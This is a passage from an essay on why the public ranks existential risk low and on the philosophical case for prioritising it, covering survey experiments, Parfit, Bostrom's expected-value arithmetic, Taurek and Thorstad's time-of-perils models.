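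This explanation fits the response "who are you to try?" rather well. Someone can accept that the risk is real, want the government to act, and still think a student is naive to make it her life's work. They don't have to resent her ambition or feel judged by her.

The ratings only partly justify that response. A student who plans to become a vaccine researcher or a treaty negotiator would not be acting as a typical citizen. The question also concerns what each actor could achieve as a whole, whereas a career decision depends on how much one more person would add. Governments can do a lot, but a junior official might add less than the tenth employee of a small charity. The ratings do show the first impression that a speaker has to overcome.

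### Two attempts to change people's priorities

If people rank extinction low because they think it falls short of some threshold, they should rank it higher when the threshold is lowered. Coleman and colleagues tested this with 1,000 Americans in January 2023. Half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million if it happened, and said how likely it would have to be to become society's highest priority. All participants then answered the same question about a risk to the whole world's population.

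As intended, the city question lowered the median threshold for extinction, from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent, presumably because people noticed how much larger the second disaster was. Participants then divided limited resources between extinction risks and five current issues (healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness). They used a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the current issue) to +3 (strongly favouring work on extinction). People who had answered the city question averaged 0.64, and the others averaged 0.54. A difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25).

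In March 2023, Coleman and colleagues gave some of their 568 American participants a 10-to-15-minute course in reasoning with expected value. One exercise described a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands if nobody prepared, so preparing was worthwhile. Most participants learned the method, and 85.4 per cent solved at least two of the three practice problems. The researchers then told them to apply the method to extinction.

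The course in expected value lowered the estimated chance of extinction from 12 per cent to 5, but changed neither the threshold (a median of 20 per cent with the course and 22 without) nor the priorities (−0.69 and −0.68). People who had practised with probabilities apparently became more cautious about giving high ones. As a result, the share of people whose own estimate fell short of their threshold rose from 60.9 to 77 per cent. Advocates who teach expected value to win people over may leave them thinking the risk is smaller.

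The first experiment lowered the threshold and the second lowered the estimate of the risk, but neither changed people's priorities. Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed and may not be based much on beliefs about the risk. They also offer less striking explanations for the second result. People may not have known how to apply the method from volcanoes to extinction, or may already have reasoned in roughly that way. The course may also have made people give more weight to the stakes but cancelled the effect by lowering their estimates.

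The word "fixed" fits poorly with the results from the two control groups, which received neither the city question nor the course. The January group averaged +0.54, slightly in favour of prioritising extinction risk, while a similar group in March averaged −0.68, in favour of the current issues. This difference of 1.2 points is about twelve times the effect of the city question. The studies also differed in question order. In March, participants estimated the chance of extinction before they set their priorities, and in January they did so afterwards. Someone who has just written down 12 per cent as the chance and 22 per cent as the threshold may feel bound to favour healthcare. If that is the reason for the difference, beliefs about the risk do affect priorities when people have those beliefs in mind. But Coleman and colleagues did not randomise the order, so this explanation is a guess.

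Another weakness of the threshold question is that it doesn't specify how much the available money would reduce the risk. A disaster's priority should depend on this as well as on its likelihood, so a participant who answered "30 per cent" had to make some assumption about it, and we don't know what it was.

### Parfit's question put to the public

Parfit expected few people to share his view that the step from near-extinction to extinction is the larger one. Schubert and colleagues tested this in studies with about 2,500 people. They replaced Parfit's nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of the population instead of 99, so that recovery would be more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last, as most did, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between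 the second and third.

Parfit was right about most people. In a British sample, only 23 per cent of those who answered the second question thought the final step, from 80 per cent dead to everyone dead, was the greater one. To find out why, Schubert and colleagues gave other participants altered versions of the scenario. In one, the catastrophe struck zebras. In another, it made people sterile without killing them. A third kept the original outcomes but added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, even after a catastrophe, and would have none if it went extinct. In the last, survivors would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression.

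The table gives the percentage who thought the final step was greater.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Among the public, all the differences from the original version are statistically significant except the American result for sterilisation. The last column comes from 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. Schubert and colleagues recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and groups concerned with existential risk. Many had probably met Parfit's argument before.

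Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term consequences. The reminder's effect supports the claim about neglect, since it roughly doubled the share who saw the final step as greater, although it told people nothing they couldn't have worked out for themselves. In both the British and American samples, people who did better on a short test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were also more likely to choose the final step.

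Neglect explains only part of the result, because 61 per cent of the Americans still thought the first step was greater after reading the reminder. The zebra result doesn't have to reflect a mistake either. A person who cares about zebras mainly as a species and about human beings mainly as individuals may reasonably mind the last zebra's death more than the last human's. Telling people that the future will be very good changes the facts of the case, since the 183 Americans surveyed in 2019 expected it to be only slightly better than the present. Someone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad if it prevents a very good future, but not if it prevents one much like the present, has a consistent view that Parfit's utilitarians could share in part.

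### The birds in the oil ponds

People who defend prioritising existential risk often blame its low ranking on scope insensitivity, where concern or willingness to pay rises little when the number affected rises greatly. The usual example is a survey from the early 1990s, in which Desvousges and colleagues asked people in Atlanta shopping malls how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. One group considered 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. A forum post titled *Scope Insensitivity* explains that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil, and that the number of birds hardly affects their answer.

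The economist Richard Carson has long disputed what this survey proves. In *Contingent Valuation*, Carson (2012) points out that participants also read what share of the bird population was at stake. The shares were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". A hundredfold increase in birds therefore looked like a small increase in the share of the population, and Carson thinks many professional ecologists would have given similar answers. Another economist, Michael Hanemann, repeated the survey in shopping malls with 1 per cent of the population in one version and 10 per cent in the other, and people offered considerably more for the larger share.

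Both sides had a stake in the argument. After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon had reason to discredit surveys that put a price on damage to nature, and it sponsored the bird survey. Carson had helped run the survey that valued preventing a similar spill at about $3 billion, roughly what Exxon paid to settle. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), he removes the most extreme answers from the bird data and finds that people were willing to pay more as the percentage rose. But he concedes that the study should probably still count as evidence of insensitivity, if one is willing to rely on a quick survey in a shopping mall.

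Carson also found 30 tests in which people offered more for a larger benefit. In two of the most careful, on pollution off Los Angeles and a conservation zone in Australia, they offered almost twice as much for the larger one. These results show that people don't always ignore scale, though they may still respond to it too weakly. Economists were still arguing about how much response is enough when Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) published *On the adequacy of scope test results*, a reply to a later article by Desvousges and two co-authors. Nobody should expect payments to rise in proportion to the benefit, because a person who would give $80 for 2,000 birds may not have $8,000 to give for 200,000.

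Carson's point about percentages cannot justify ranking extinction low, since extinction kills the whole population. The point is also less convincing when the victims are people. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* describes the same habit in judgments about human lives, where saving 1,000 people out of 2,000 may seem worthwhile but saving 1,000 out of 99,000 may seem "a drop in the bucket". An ecologist has good reason to care about the share of a species that survives, but it is much harder to explain to one of the thousand why her rescue is worth less because more people are in danger.

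The city question gives more direct evidence about extinction. Thinking about a city first halved people's threshold, which should not have happened if they had already taken the size of the disaster into account. Some may only have wanted to look consistent, because a person who demands a 20 per cent risk for a city can hardly demand 30 per cent for the world. Still, the answers suggest that many people had not thought much about scale until the survey prompted them to.

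### Bias, preference or doubt

Scope insensitivity therefore explains some of the high thresholds. It explains the low ranking less well, because people who thought about scale and lowered their thresholds still gave almost the same priorities.

Those priorities may express a settled preference for people alive now. Coleman and colleagues say people may consider relieving present suffering much more urgent than protecting humanity's future, but that they did not examine this rigorously. The sterilisation version of Parfit's question gives the idea some support. Nobody dies in it, and most of the loss falls on people who don't yet exist, but 71 per cent of the Americans still thought the first step was greater.

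Two other results count against the idea that people simply favour those alive now. When participants rated reasons why extinction would be bad, the loss of all human progress and the duty to protect future generations were among the most strongly endorsed, alongside the pain of those who would die. And people ranked car crashes last of the eight issues, below extinction, although crashes kill people every day. The top-ranked issues are broad public services and forms of hardship that people can see around them, so participants may have been ranking how much government attention each area needs.

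People may also dismiss existential risk because they doubt that anyone knows how to reduce it. The 92.4 per cent who thought humanity could reduce the risk had to agree only that some action would help "at least slightly". When Coleman and colleagues asked participants in the expected-value study whether society could *meaningfully* reduce the risk this century, 66.9 per cent answered above the midpoint. Some of those people may still think that useful measures are very hard to identify, or that extinction will come sooner or later whatever we do. Carson notes that many people trust governments less to deliver very large projects than small ones. If so, people can sensibly make a modest offer for a huge benefit because they don't believe it will be delivered.

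Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which more than half of Americans called climate change a very or moderately big problem, but only a quarter thought the world was equipped to deal with it. According to Columbia Gorge News, Billet and colleagues found that people who thought the end of the world was near and that humans were causing it supported more extreme action against global threats, while people who thought divine forces were in control were less likely to support prevention. These correlations suggest that people's priorities are related to their beliefs, but they don't show that one causes the other.

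None of the surveys so far asked people to explain their answers. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans to explain their views on a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier survey, 59 per cent had agreed with the statement and 26 per cent had disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons that a new sample of objectors gave. The most common, at 36 per cent, was that other problems mattered more. AI would not cause extinction according to 23.4 per cent, and 21.6 per cent said that it was not a threat yet. Only 2.9 per cent mentioned science fiction.

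Many of the objectors who cited "other problems" had other global dangers in mind, rather than helping people here and now. They named nuclear war, pandemics and above all climate change, and one wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". They were comparing risks, and someone who holds that view might well admire a person who works on nuclear disarmament. The statement itself mentioned nuclear war and pandemics, which probably made those comparisons more common.

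Many objectors, then, do doubt the danger from AI or think it is far off. Specialists disagree about it even more widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe that range from effectively zero to 99 per cent, and finds that the AI experts who know least about safety research are also the least concerned. Learning about the field may have made the others worry, or people who were already worried may have chosen to read about it. Either way, a machine-learning researcher who calls the cause naive may well be disputing the risk itself, in which case telling him how many lives are at stake would not address his objection.

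## The reply that the size of the stakes matters

Defenders of prioritising existential risk mostly answer their critics by pointing to the number of people at stake. This will not persuade anyone who thinks the risk is zero. It suits people like most of Coleman's participants, who thought extinction possible and bad but would sooner pay for healthcare. The reply has four steps:

1. It matters how many people an action helps or harms.
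2. This remains true at very large numbers, so that the billionth person counts for about as much as the first.
3. Some things that people can do now would lower existential risk.
4. So, other things equal, those things deserve priority.

The condition "other things equal" matters a lot, because an action may lower the risk by so little that the same money would do more good in a clinic. We therefore also need to know how much a given effort achieves and what else the money could have bought. EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk* similarly warns against assuming that a moral view puts reducing existential risk first just because the view counts it as good.

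### Counting people without being a utilitarian

People can accept this reasoning without being utilitarians, though many meet it as part of utilitarianism and reject both. A scale-sensitive (or "scope-sensitive") ethics is any moral view on which the number of people an action helps or harms matters a great deal, even when that number is very large. Someone can hold such a view while valuing friendship and knowledge for their own sake, refusing to lie for the greater good, and putting her own children first in daily life. If she also accepts a duty to help avert disasters, and thinks it is stronger for larger disasters, she will often agree with a utilitarian about pandemics, because preventing them rarely requires anyone to lie or neglect a child. *Near-Utilitarian Alternatives*, a chapter of an online textbook, likewise finds that adding moral constraints to utilitarianism makes little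 practical difference.

In *On caring*, Soares defends both claims about numbers without starting from a moral theory. He compares his feeling of concern to a meter built for about 150 people, which reads no higher for a billion people in trouble than for a million. He thinks this is a fault in the meter, and that caring about a large problem means acting as its size requires even when the feeling doesn't keep up. He compares this to courage, which means doing the right thing while afraid.

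His example is Daniel, a student at the time of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Daniel imagines walking along the beach and meeting volunteers who have more oiled birds than they can wash. He would give three minutes of his time to save one bird, or $3 for someone else to do it. Thousands of birds are in the same state, so he multiplies, and concludes that saving them is worth at least two months' hard work or $50,000 to him. Then he thinks of hunger, war, neglected children and the future of humanity, and finds that by the same method they are worth far more to him than he has to give. So he doesn't give the $50,000 to the birds, because there is too much else to do first.

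Daniel starts from a price he would willingly pay, which he did not derive from a theory. But he assumes that the last bird is worth as much as the first. A sceptic could say that Daniel would pay $3 for one bird on one walk, but that he never agreed to pay it 17,000 times.

The sceptic might prefer a view on which concern levels off as the number of lives grows. Such a view is attractive because it stops tiny chances of enormous payoffs from outweighing everything else. Suppose that one life counts for one unit, ten lives for two, a hundred for three, and so on. Saving 10<sup>16</sup> lives would then count for only about 1.6 times as much as saving eight billion. But a commenter on Gavin Leech's post *Existential risk as common cause* (2018) points out that, on views of this kind, saving one life and then another counts for more than saving two at once. It is hard to see why the value of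 a rescue should depend on how we divide it up.

### Bostrom's calculation

The best-known version of the arithmetic comes from Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He starts from 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, which is the total if a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years and each lives for a century:

10<sup>9</sup> people × 10<sup>9</sup> years ÷ 100 years per life = 10<sup>16</sup> lives

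He then supposes that someone reduces existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point, for instance from 10 per cent to 9.999999 per cent. The probability has fallen by 10<sup>−8</sup>, or one in a hundred million:

10<sup>16</sup> lives × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> lives

So this tiny reduction has the same expected value as saving a hundred million people. Bostrom considers 10<sup>16</sup> conservative. The table applies the same reduction to the people alive today and to two larger estimates, reported on the EA Forum, for what the resources of the universe could support.

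| Who counts | Number of lives | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 80 |
| Future people on Earth | 10<sup>16</sup> | 10<sup>8</sup> |
| Biological humans across the universe | 10<sup>35</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Digital minds across the universe | 10<sup>58</sup> | 10<sup>50</sup> |

The answer depends almost entirely on whose lives the donor counts. One of Leech's commenters puts the cost of saving a life with malaria nets at $3,500. At that price, a donor who counts only people alive today should pay up to $280,000 for the reduction in risk, while one who counts Bostrom's future people should pay up to $350 billion.

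Bostrom's multiplication is correct, but it assumes that humanity goes on to have its full future once it escapes this risk, an assumption Thorstad disputes. It also assumes that we know which actions lower the risk, but no one could detect a change of one in a hundred million, or tell a reduction from an equal increase. In *On saving the world*, Soares himself lists arguments from high stakes among the errors he tried to avoid while making up his mind about AI.

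### Whether benefits to different people add up

Bostrom adds up tiny chances across an enormous number of people, but some philosophers think benefits to different people don't add up at all. Taurek (1977) writes in *Should the numbers count?* that "suffering is not additive in this way", because many minor headaches don't amount to anyone's having a migraine.

Moreno (2022) explains Taurek's main example in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* Five people will each die without a fifth of your supply of a drug, and a sixth, David, will die without all of it. Most people would save the five. Taurek asks whom that would be better for. It would be better for each of the five and worse for David, but nobody suffers five deaths, so five deaths are not worse than one for anyone. Weyma Lübbe, who holds a similar view, would toss a coin because that gives all six the highest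 equal chance of surviving.

This doesn't undermine the case for preventing extinction as such. If everyone is in danger, rescuing everyone is better for each of them, and nobody is in David's position. It becomes a problem when money is short, as when Moreno imagines a philanthropist who must choose between malaria nets and research on AI alignment. Someone who refuses to add up benefits would prioritise the individual with the strongest claim. In Bostrom's example, each of the 10<sup>16</sup> people gains one chance in a hundred million, so each has a very weak claim compared with a child who will die of malaria this year without a net. Moreno concludes that this kind of view favours the near and medium term over the distant future.

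A follower of Taurek can still give weight to numbers in some cases. Suppose the six had to agree on a rule before they knew which of them would need the whole supply. A rule of saving the five would give each of the six a five-in-six chance of survival, compared with one in two for a coin toss, so all six would choose that rule. Moreno doubts that we can extend this argument to future generations, because people alive today already know which group they are in.

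*Don't Count on Taurek* (2014) notes that even many non-consequentialists, who deny that results alone make actions right or wrong, think Taurek goes too far. In *Aggregation and two moral methods* (2005), Kamm revisits arguments that she and Thomas Scanlon have given for counting numbers, including the tie-breaking argument. If we can save either one person or two others, the one person's claim balances the claim of one of the two, and the remaining person's claim breaks the tie. Michael Otsuka, who has criticised these arguments, describes a principle on which we must consider each person's claim separately, never in combination with others. Letting the remaining person break the tie seems to violate this principle, since her claim alone is no stronger than that of the person we leave to die.

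A common compromise is to let numbers count only among harms of similar seriousness, so that no number of headaches can outweigh a death. This view seems to favour preventing extinction, because extinction kills people. But Heikkinen argues in a 2022 working paper that the compromise also conflicts with strong longtermism, the view that the far future is the most important consideration in what we do today. The conflict is clearest when the harms are uncertain. If we first discount each death by its probability, a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of death may be too slight to weigh against a certain death. Heikkinen advises longtermists to argue against such views rather than try to accommodate them.

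Refusing to add up small risks makes some worthwhile precautions hard to justify. Suppose a crash barrier would spare each of a million drivers a one-in-100,000 chance of death. Each driver has only a weak claim to it, but it would save about ten of them, and most of us would want the government to build it. A defender of Taurek could answer that the barrier is almost certain to save somebody, whereas Bostrom's reduction will almost certainly save nobody. The cases do differ in that way, but the answer becomes less convincing as the reduction grows, and it would be a weak objection to a programme that lowered the risk by a whole percentage point.

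### People who don't exist yet

In *On 'On Caring'*, a writer who admires Soares's essay but shares few of its intuitions says they don't feel strongly about potential people. All else equal, the writer is indifferent between a world of 800 million people and a world of 80 billion. More art and beauty would be nice, but nobody could take in more than a fraction of it, and the writer prefers a thriving society of 10,000 to a dysfunctional one of a million. The writer also doubts that we can put numbers on such things the way utilitarians do. Anyone who agrees will consider only the top row of the table.

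*In defense of stakes sensitivity*, by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, argues that possible people are not too abstract to matter. We have a reason not to create a child whose life would be miserable, and we can act on it for the child's sake even though the child will then never exist. Chappell sees no barrier in principle to a similar reason for creating happy lives. Many people accept the reason not to create miserable lives but reject the reason to create happy ones. They can say that a miserable child would have something to complain of, while a happy child who never exists has no complaint. So even if Chappell is right that we can act for the sake of people who never exist, that may not show that we should want more people to exist.

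For someone who counts only existing people, the case for prioritising existential risk depends on how much it costs to reduce that risk. Leech at first meant to exempt such people from his argument, then decided that they probably have to act too if the chance of extinction in the next 80 years is high enough, perhaps 1 per cent. But a risk that large could still be expensive to reduce.

His commenters' figures for the cost of saving a life differ by a factor of up to 500,000. One of them, taking a model by Gregory Lewis at face value, gives $100,000 for each present life saved, which is 29 times the $3,500 for malaria nets. Another cites estimates of $3 to $1,000 for work on AI, and of 20 cents to $400 for developing alternative foods in case agriculture fails globally. The first commenter adds that the $100,000 figure applies only to donations, and that someone who cares only about existing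 people might still do the most good with a career reducing existential risk.

### Values that need survivors

Leech's own argument doesn't depend on counting lives. He imagines a person who thinks only art makes life worth living. Extinction would end art, so this person has a reason to prevent it. The same goes for almost anything else one might value. Leech borrows a list of more than a hundred values from Caspar Oesterheld, including friendship, tradition, monogamy and punctuality, and nearly all of them need someone to be alive. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* also argues, more simply, that we will have the chance to solve our other problems as long as civilisation survives.

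Leech himself says it is unsurprising that the end of the world would be bad from many points of view. To show that the art lover should work on existential risk, he must also show that extinction is fairly likely, fairly soon, and preventable. A novelist needs food to write, but if she has enough to eat, she should work on her novel. Leech is 70 per cent confident in the argument and adds that we should be suspicious when so many different views appear to lead to the same conclusion.

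One commenter objected that cruelty, injustice and suffering also need survivors, so anyone who mainly wants to end them has a reason to favour extinction. Leech asked how many people have this as their primary value. A few philosophers think extinction would be for the best. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* quotes David Benatar's claim that it would be better if there were no more people, and cites Todd May, who takes the idea seriously because of what humans do to animals. Most people, though, think human life is worth continuing.

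A larger group can avoid the argument by using a distinction that Leech takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Promoting a value means bringing about more of it, while honouring it means acting on it oneself. Someone who honours honesty won't tell a lie, even to prevent five other people from lying. Kantians and Aristotelians tend to think of morality in terms of honouring values, so they needn't ask how to maximise honesty over the next billion years. They may still think that generosity requires them to help prevent a disaster, but because that duty comes from generosity, other generous acts could fulfil it too.

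In *Existential risk*, Ord (2020) offers two further reasons that don't depend on the number of future people. One is that an existential catastrophe would betray our past. EA Forum connects this with Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Earlier generations built up science, art and institutions that none of them could complete, and a generation that let it all end would fail them. But we don't think we owe it to our ancestors to continue everything they started, since many of them also worked to establish empires and wipe out rival religions. The duty has to be to continue the worthwhile part of what they began, and it is hard to say how much the living should give up for it.

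The other reason is about humanity's character. Ord suggests that we can judge humanity as a whole by the virtues we apply to a person, and that by neglecting these risks it shows "a staggering deficiency of patience, prudence, and wisdom". This criticism holds whether the future contains a million people or 10<sup>16</sup>, just as a man who drives drunk is reckless even with only one passenger. However, it applies mainly to governments and to humanity collectively, not to individuals such as a nurse who never thinks about pandemics.

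These appeals give more people reason to want someone to work on existential risk. They do less to show that it should come before everything else, because they lack the huge multiplier that drives Bostrom's result. According to the EA Forum, existential risk may be harder to reduce than some other problems and perhaps no more neglected, in which case it comes first only for people who consider it far more important.

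### How much it can demand

Even if preventing extinction would do the most good, we may not be obliged to work on it. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill try to establish this obligation with a principle that Chappell defends. According to this principle, we ought to choose one of the best options available when the stakes are very high, the sacrifice is comparatively minor, and no serious moral constraint stands in the way.

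Charlotte Unruh rejects the principle. She thinks we have a duty to help others often enough, with latitude in choosing how, but no general duty to make things go as well as possible. Chappell answers with an example. A person is drowning, and you have your finger on a button that would send a robot lifeguard. Surely you may not refuse to press it because you are personally committed to promoting music. If a second button would support the arts and you can press only one, perhaps you may choose the arts. But if the first button would instead stop a genocide, Chappell thinks it would be indecent to choose anything else.

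Pressing a button requires no sacrifice, though, while a career takes up forty years. Greaves and MacAskill's principle applies only where the sacrifice is comparatively minor, so it is most relevant to someone who has already decided to give money away and is choosing between charities. Chappell might reply that a major sacrifice is still comparatively minor when the future of humanity is at stake. If so, the principle is much more demanding than the buttons make it seem.

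Mogensen raises a different objection in *Staking our future*, arguing that we should not let high stakes override every other moral consideration. According to a commenter on Chappell's essay, Mogensen's view is that the benefits may add up when we ask which outcome is best but not when we ask what we have most reason to do. We could then have only a weak reason to perform an action with superb results. Chappell finds this incoherent because we would have to think that we ought to do one thing while hoping that we fail and do the other.

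Chappell also thinks Unruh's focus on duty sets too low a standard, because a good person wants to act well, not just avoid doing wrong. A teacher who accepts this argument need not feel she has failed in a duty, although she may wonder whether she could do more good elsewhere.

The writer who replied to Soares doesn't want to put one goal above the others. A lifetime would not be long enough for any one of mathematics, novels, music or travel. The writer occasionally gives to good causes, admits that this may be inconsistent, and is drawn to large problems mainly because fixing systems that work badly is appealing. Soares would not call this a moral failing, since he says that nobody needs to share his viewpoint to be a good person. He also says that guilt is a poor long-term motive.

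### Ranking aims and ranking people

This reply is about which problems are most important, not who is best placed to solve them. Someone can believe that preventing extinction matters more than anything else and still expect to contribute almost nothing to it, just as someone can think cancer is the worst disease in the world without claiming to be able to cure it.

Soares came close to this position. In *On saving the world*, he writes that he was terrified that the most he could do was earn money and donate it, but that he would have done it anyway because the goal was "to save the world, not to satisfy Nate". He does not claim to feel more than other people do. In *On caring*, he writes that prominent altruists don't have stronger feelings of care than anyone else and have only learned not to trust those feelings as a measure of how much something matters.

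A particular person may even have nothing useful to do for the most important aim. Leech observes that most people are neither technical researchers nor willing to go into government, so their main contribution is money. He thinks most people would be free to go back to promoting whatever else they value if the organisations working on existential risk had all the money they could use.

This answers the charge that the speaker overrates her own abilities, as long as she keeps the two rankings apart. It doesn't help a student who moves from "this is the most important problem" to "so I am the one to lead the work on it". She can also still be accused of arrogance about her judgement, because someone who says that governments and charities have their priorities wrong is claiming to see something they have missed, even if she expects to play only a minor role herself. Her defence has to be the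 argument itself, which other people can check without knowing anything about her.

Soares's argument about long odds applies to people who do hope to make a large difference. At fourteen, he reasoned that if everybody gave up because they couldn't succeed, the one person in a million who could would never try. He concluded that a million people had better try. One reader liked this conclusion because it made the goal seem less frightening. Saving the world had never seemed to her like a coherent goal, but she found it easier to think about being one of a million people working on the same problem.

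The argument can mean two things. If exactly one person in a million can succeed and nobody knows who it is, the chance of success is the share of people who try, and it halves if half of them are discouraged. If each person has an independent one-in-a-million chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent if a million people try and 39 per cent if half a million do. With eight billion lives at stake, a one-in-a-million chance of saving them is worth 8,000 expected lives. But Soares's "one in a million" is a figure of speech, and if the real chance is one in a trillion, the expected value is less than a hundredth of a life.

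The same reasoning would also support a million people working on the wrong problem. Soares first used it to justify redesigning the government. Finding the one person who can succeed also does not require a million people to give up their careers. Most could spend a few months on the problem, find that they have no special talent for it, and go back to what they were doing.

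## Checking the arithmetic behind the reply

Bostrom's estimate of a hundred million expected lives depends on humanity lasting another billion years once it escapes the present danger. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that people who think the world is very dangerous can't easily assume this, because the danger will probably still be there next century. If he is right, the advocates' calculation is naive even if they are right about the risk.

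### What one safer century is worth

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets the value of a century only by surviving it. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20 per cent, the whole future is worth only four centuries.

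Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

The risk cancels out because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but less future to gain. If r is 20 per cent and f is 10 per cent, the chance of survival rises from 80 to 82 per cent. Survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is 0.02 × 5, or a tenth of a century. If r is 2 per cent, the chance rises from 98 to 98.2 per cent and survival is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century.

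A tenth of a century is still about 80 billion years of life in a world of eight billion people, but removing a tenth of all existential risk would be a remarkable achievement. Bostrom considers a much smaller reduction, one in a hundred million, in a scenario where each century contains a billion lives. On this model, with a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, surviving this century is worth five billion lives, so his reduction saves 50 lives rather than a hundred million. That is fewer than the 80 we get by counting only the eight billion people alive today.

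Advocates usually insist that the risk is high and critics that it is low. Thorstad points out that, on this model, each claim supports the other side's case. Taking one percentage point off a 20 per cent risk gains a twentieth of a century, while taking it off a 2 per cent risk gains half a century. Advocates can answer that a large risk is probably easier to reduce by a percentage point than a small one.

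A constant risk also works much like a discount rate. At 20 per cent per century, a benefit ten thousand years away counts for about a five-billionth of the same benefit today. The reduction comes from the high chance that future people will never exist, so it applies even if we value them as much as people alive today.

Thorstad tries several ways to restore the large numbers. If the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth gains half a century. If value grows with the square of time, the cut gains 4.5 centuries. If it grows with the cube, as it might if people settled space in every direction, the gain is about 60 centuries. If value doesn't grow, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century gains only five-ninths of a century. These gains become enormous only when the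 risk is already low. At a risk of 0.2 per cent, with value growing with the square of time, the same one-tenth cut is worth about 50,000 centuries.

### The time of perils

Advocates who think the present risk is high can still get an enormous value if they expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have become powerful enough to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control that power. Thorstad models this as N centuries of high risk r, followed by a much lower risk for ever. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

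fv[1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>] + fr(1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup> × S

where S is the value of a future that starts after the perils. The first part is never more than fv, the answer from the simple model. The second part multiplies the extra chance of surviving this century by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous ones and by the value of the safe future. The table gives the result, in centuries, when r is 20 per cent and f is 10 per cent.

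| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 per cent | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 per cent | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

So the time of perils has to be short, and the risk after it has to be very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long life, so she should spend nearly everything she has on staying alive. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she may as well enjoy the time she has left.

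Thorstad doubts that we are in the first person's position. Pessimists think the risk is high because of powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details of how this would happen or how much it would help. For example, people in a united world would care about everyone's survival, not just their own country's. For a country with a twentieth of the world's population, this would make extinction at most twenty times as important, but Thorstad thinks the risk has to fall by far more than that.

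Thorstad takes more seriously an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which consumption raises the risk and work on safety lowers it. As people get richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose by dying, so they move labour into safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad replies that engineered pandemics and rogue AI come from technology more than from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. Ord himself worries that someone could use a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth to steer one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country would prefer to leave the expense to the others.

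Some people hope that settling other planets would end the perils. This would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts this century's risk from all natural causes at one in ten thousand and the total risk at one in six. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth.

Thorstad sets one argument aside in a footnote, saying only that the question is too complicated for the space he has. The argument is that advanced AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage the other risks. Many pessimists consider AI one of the largest dangers, so they may well think that the next century or two will bring either catastrophe or an end to the time of perils.

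The expected gain can also be very large even if Thorstad's objections are right. Suppose someone gives a 1 per cent chance to a version of the hypothesis in which the perils last two centuries and the later risk is one in a million per century. If that version is true, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains about 16,000 centuries. A 1 per cent chance of that gain is worth 160 centuries in expectation, far more than anything the simple model offers. Thorstad finds the arguments for a time of perils inconclusive, but a reader who agrees could easily still be 1 per cent confident. However, the less confident the reader is, the more the case depends on a small chance of a very large gain.

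### Three published estimates

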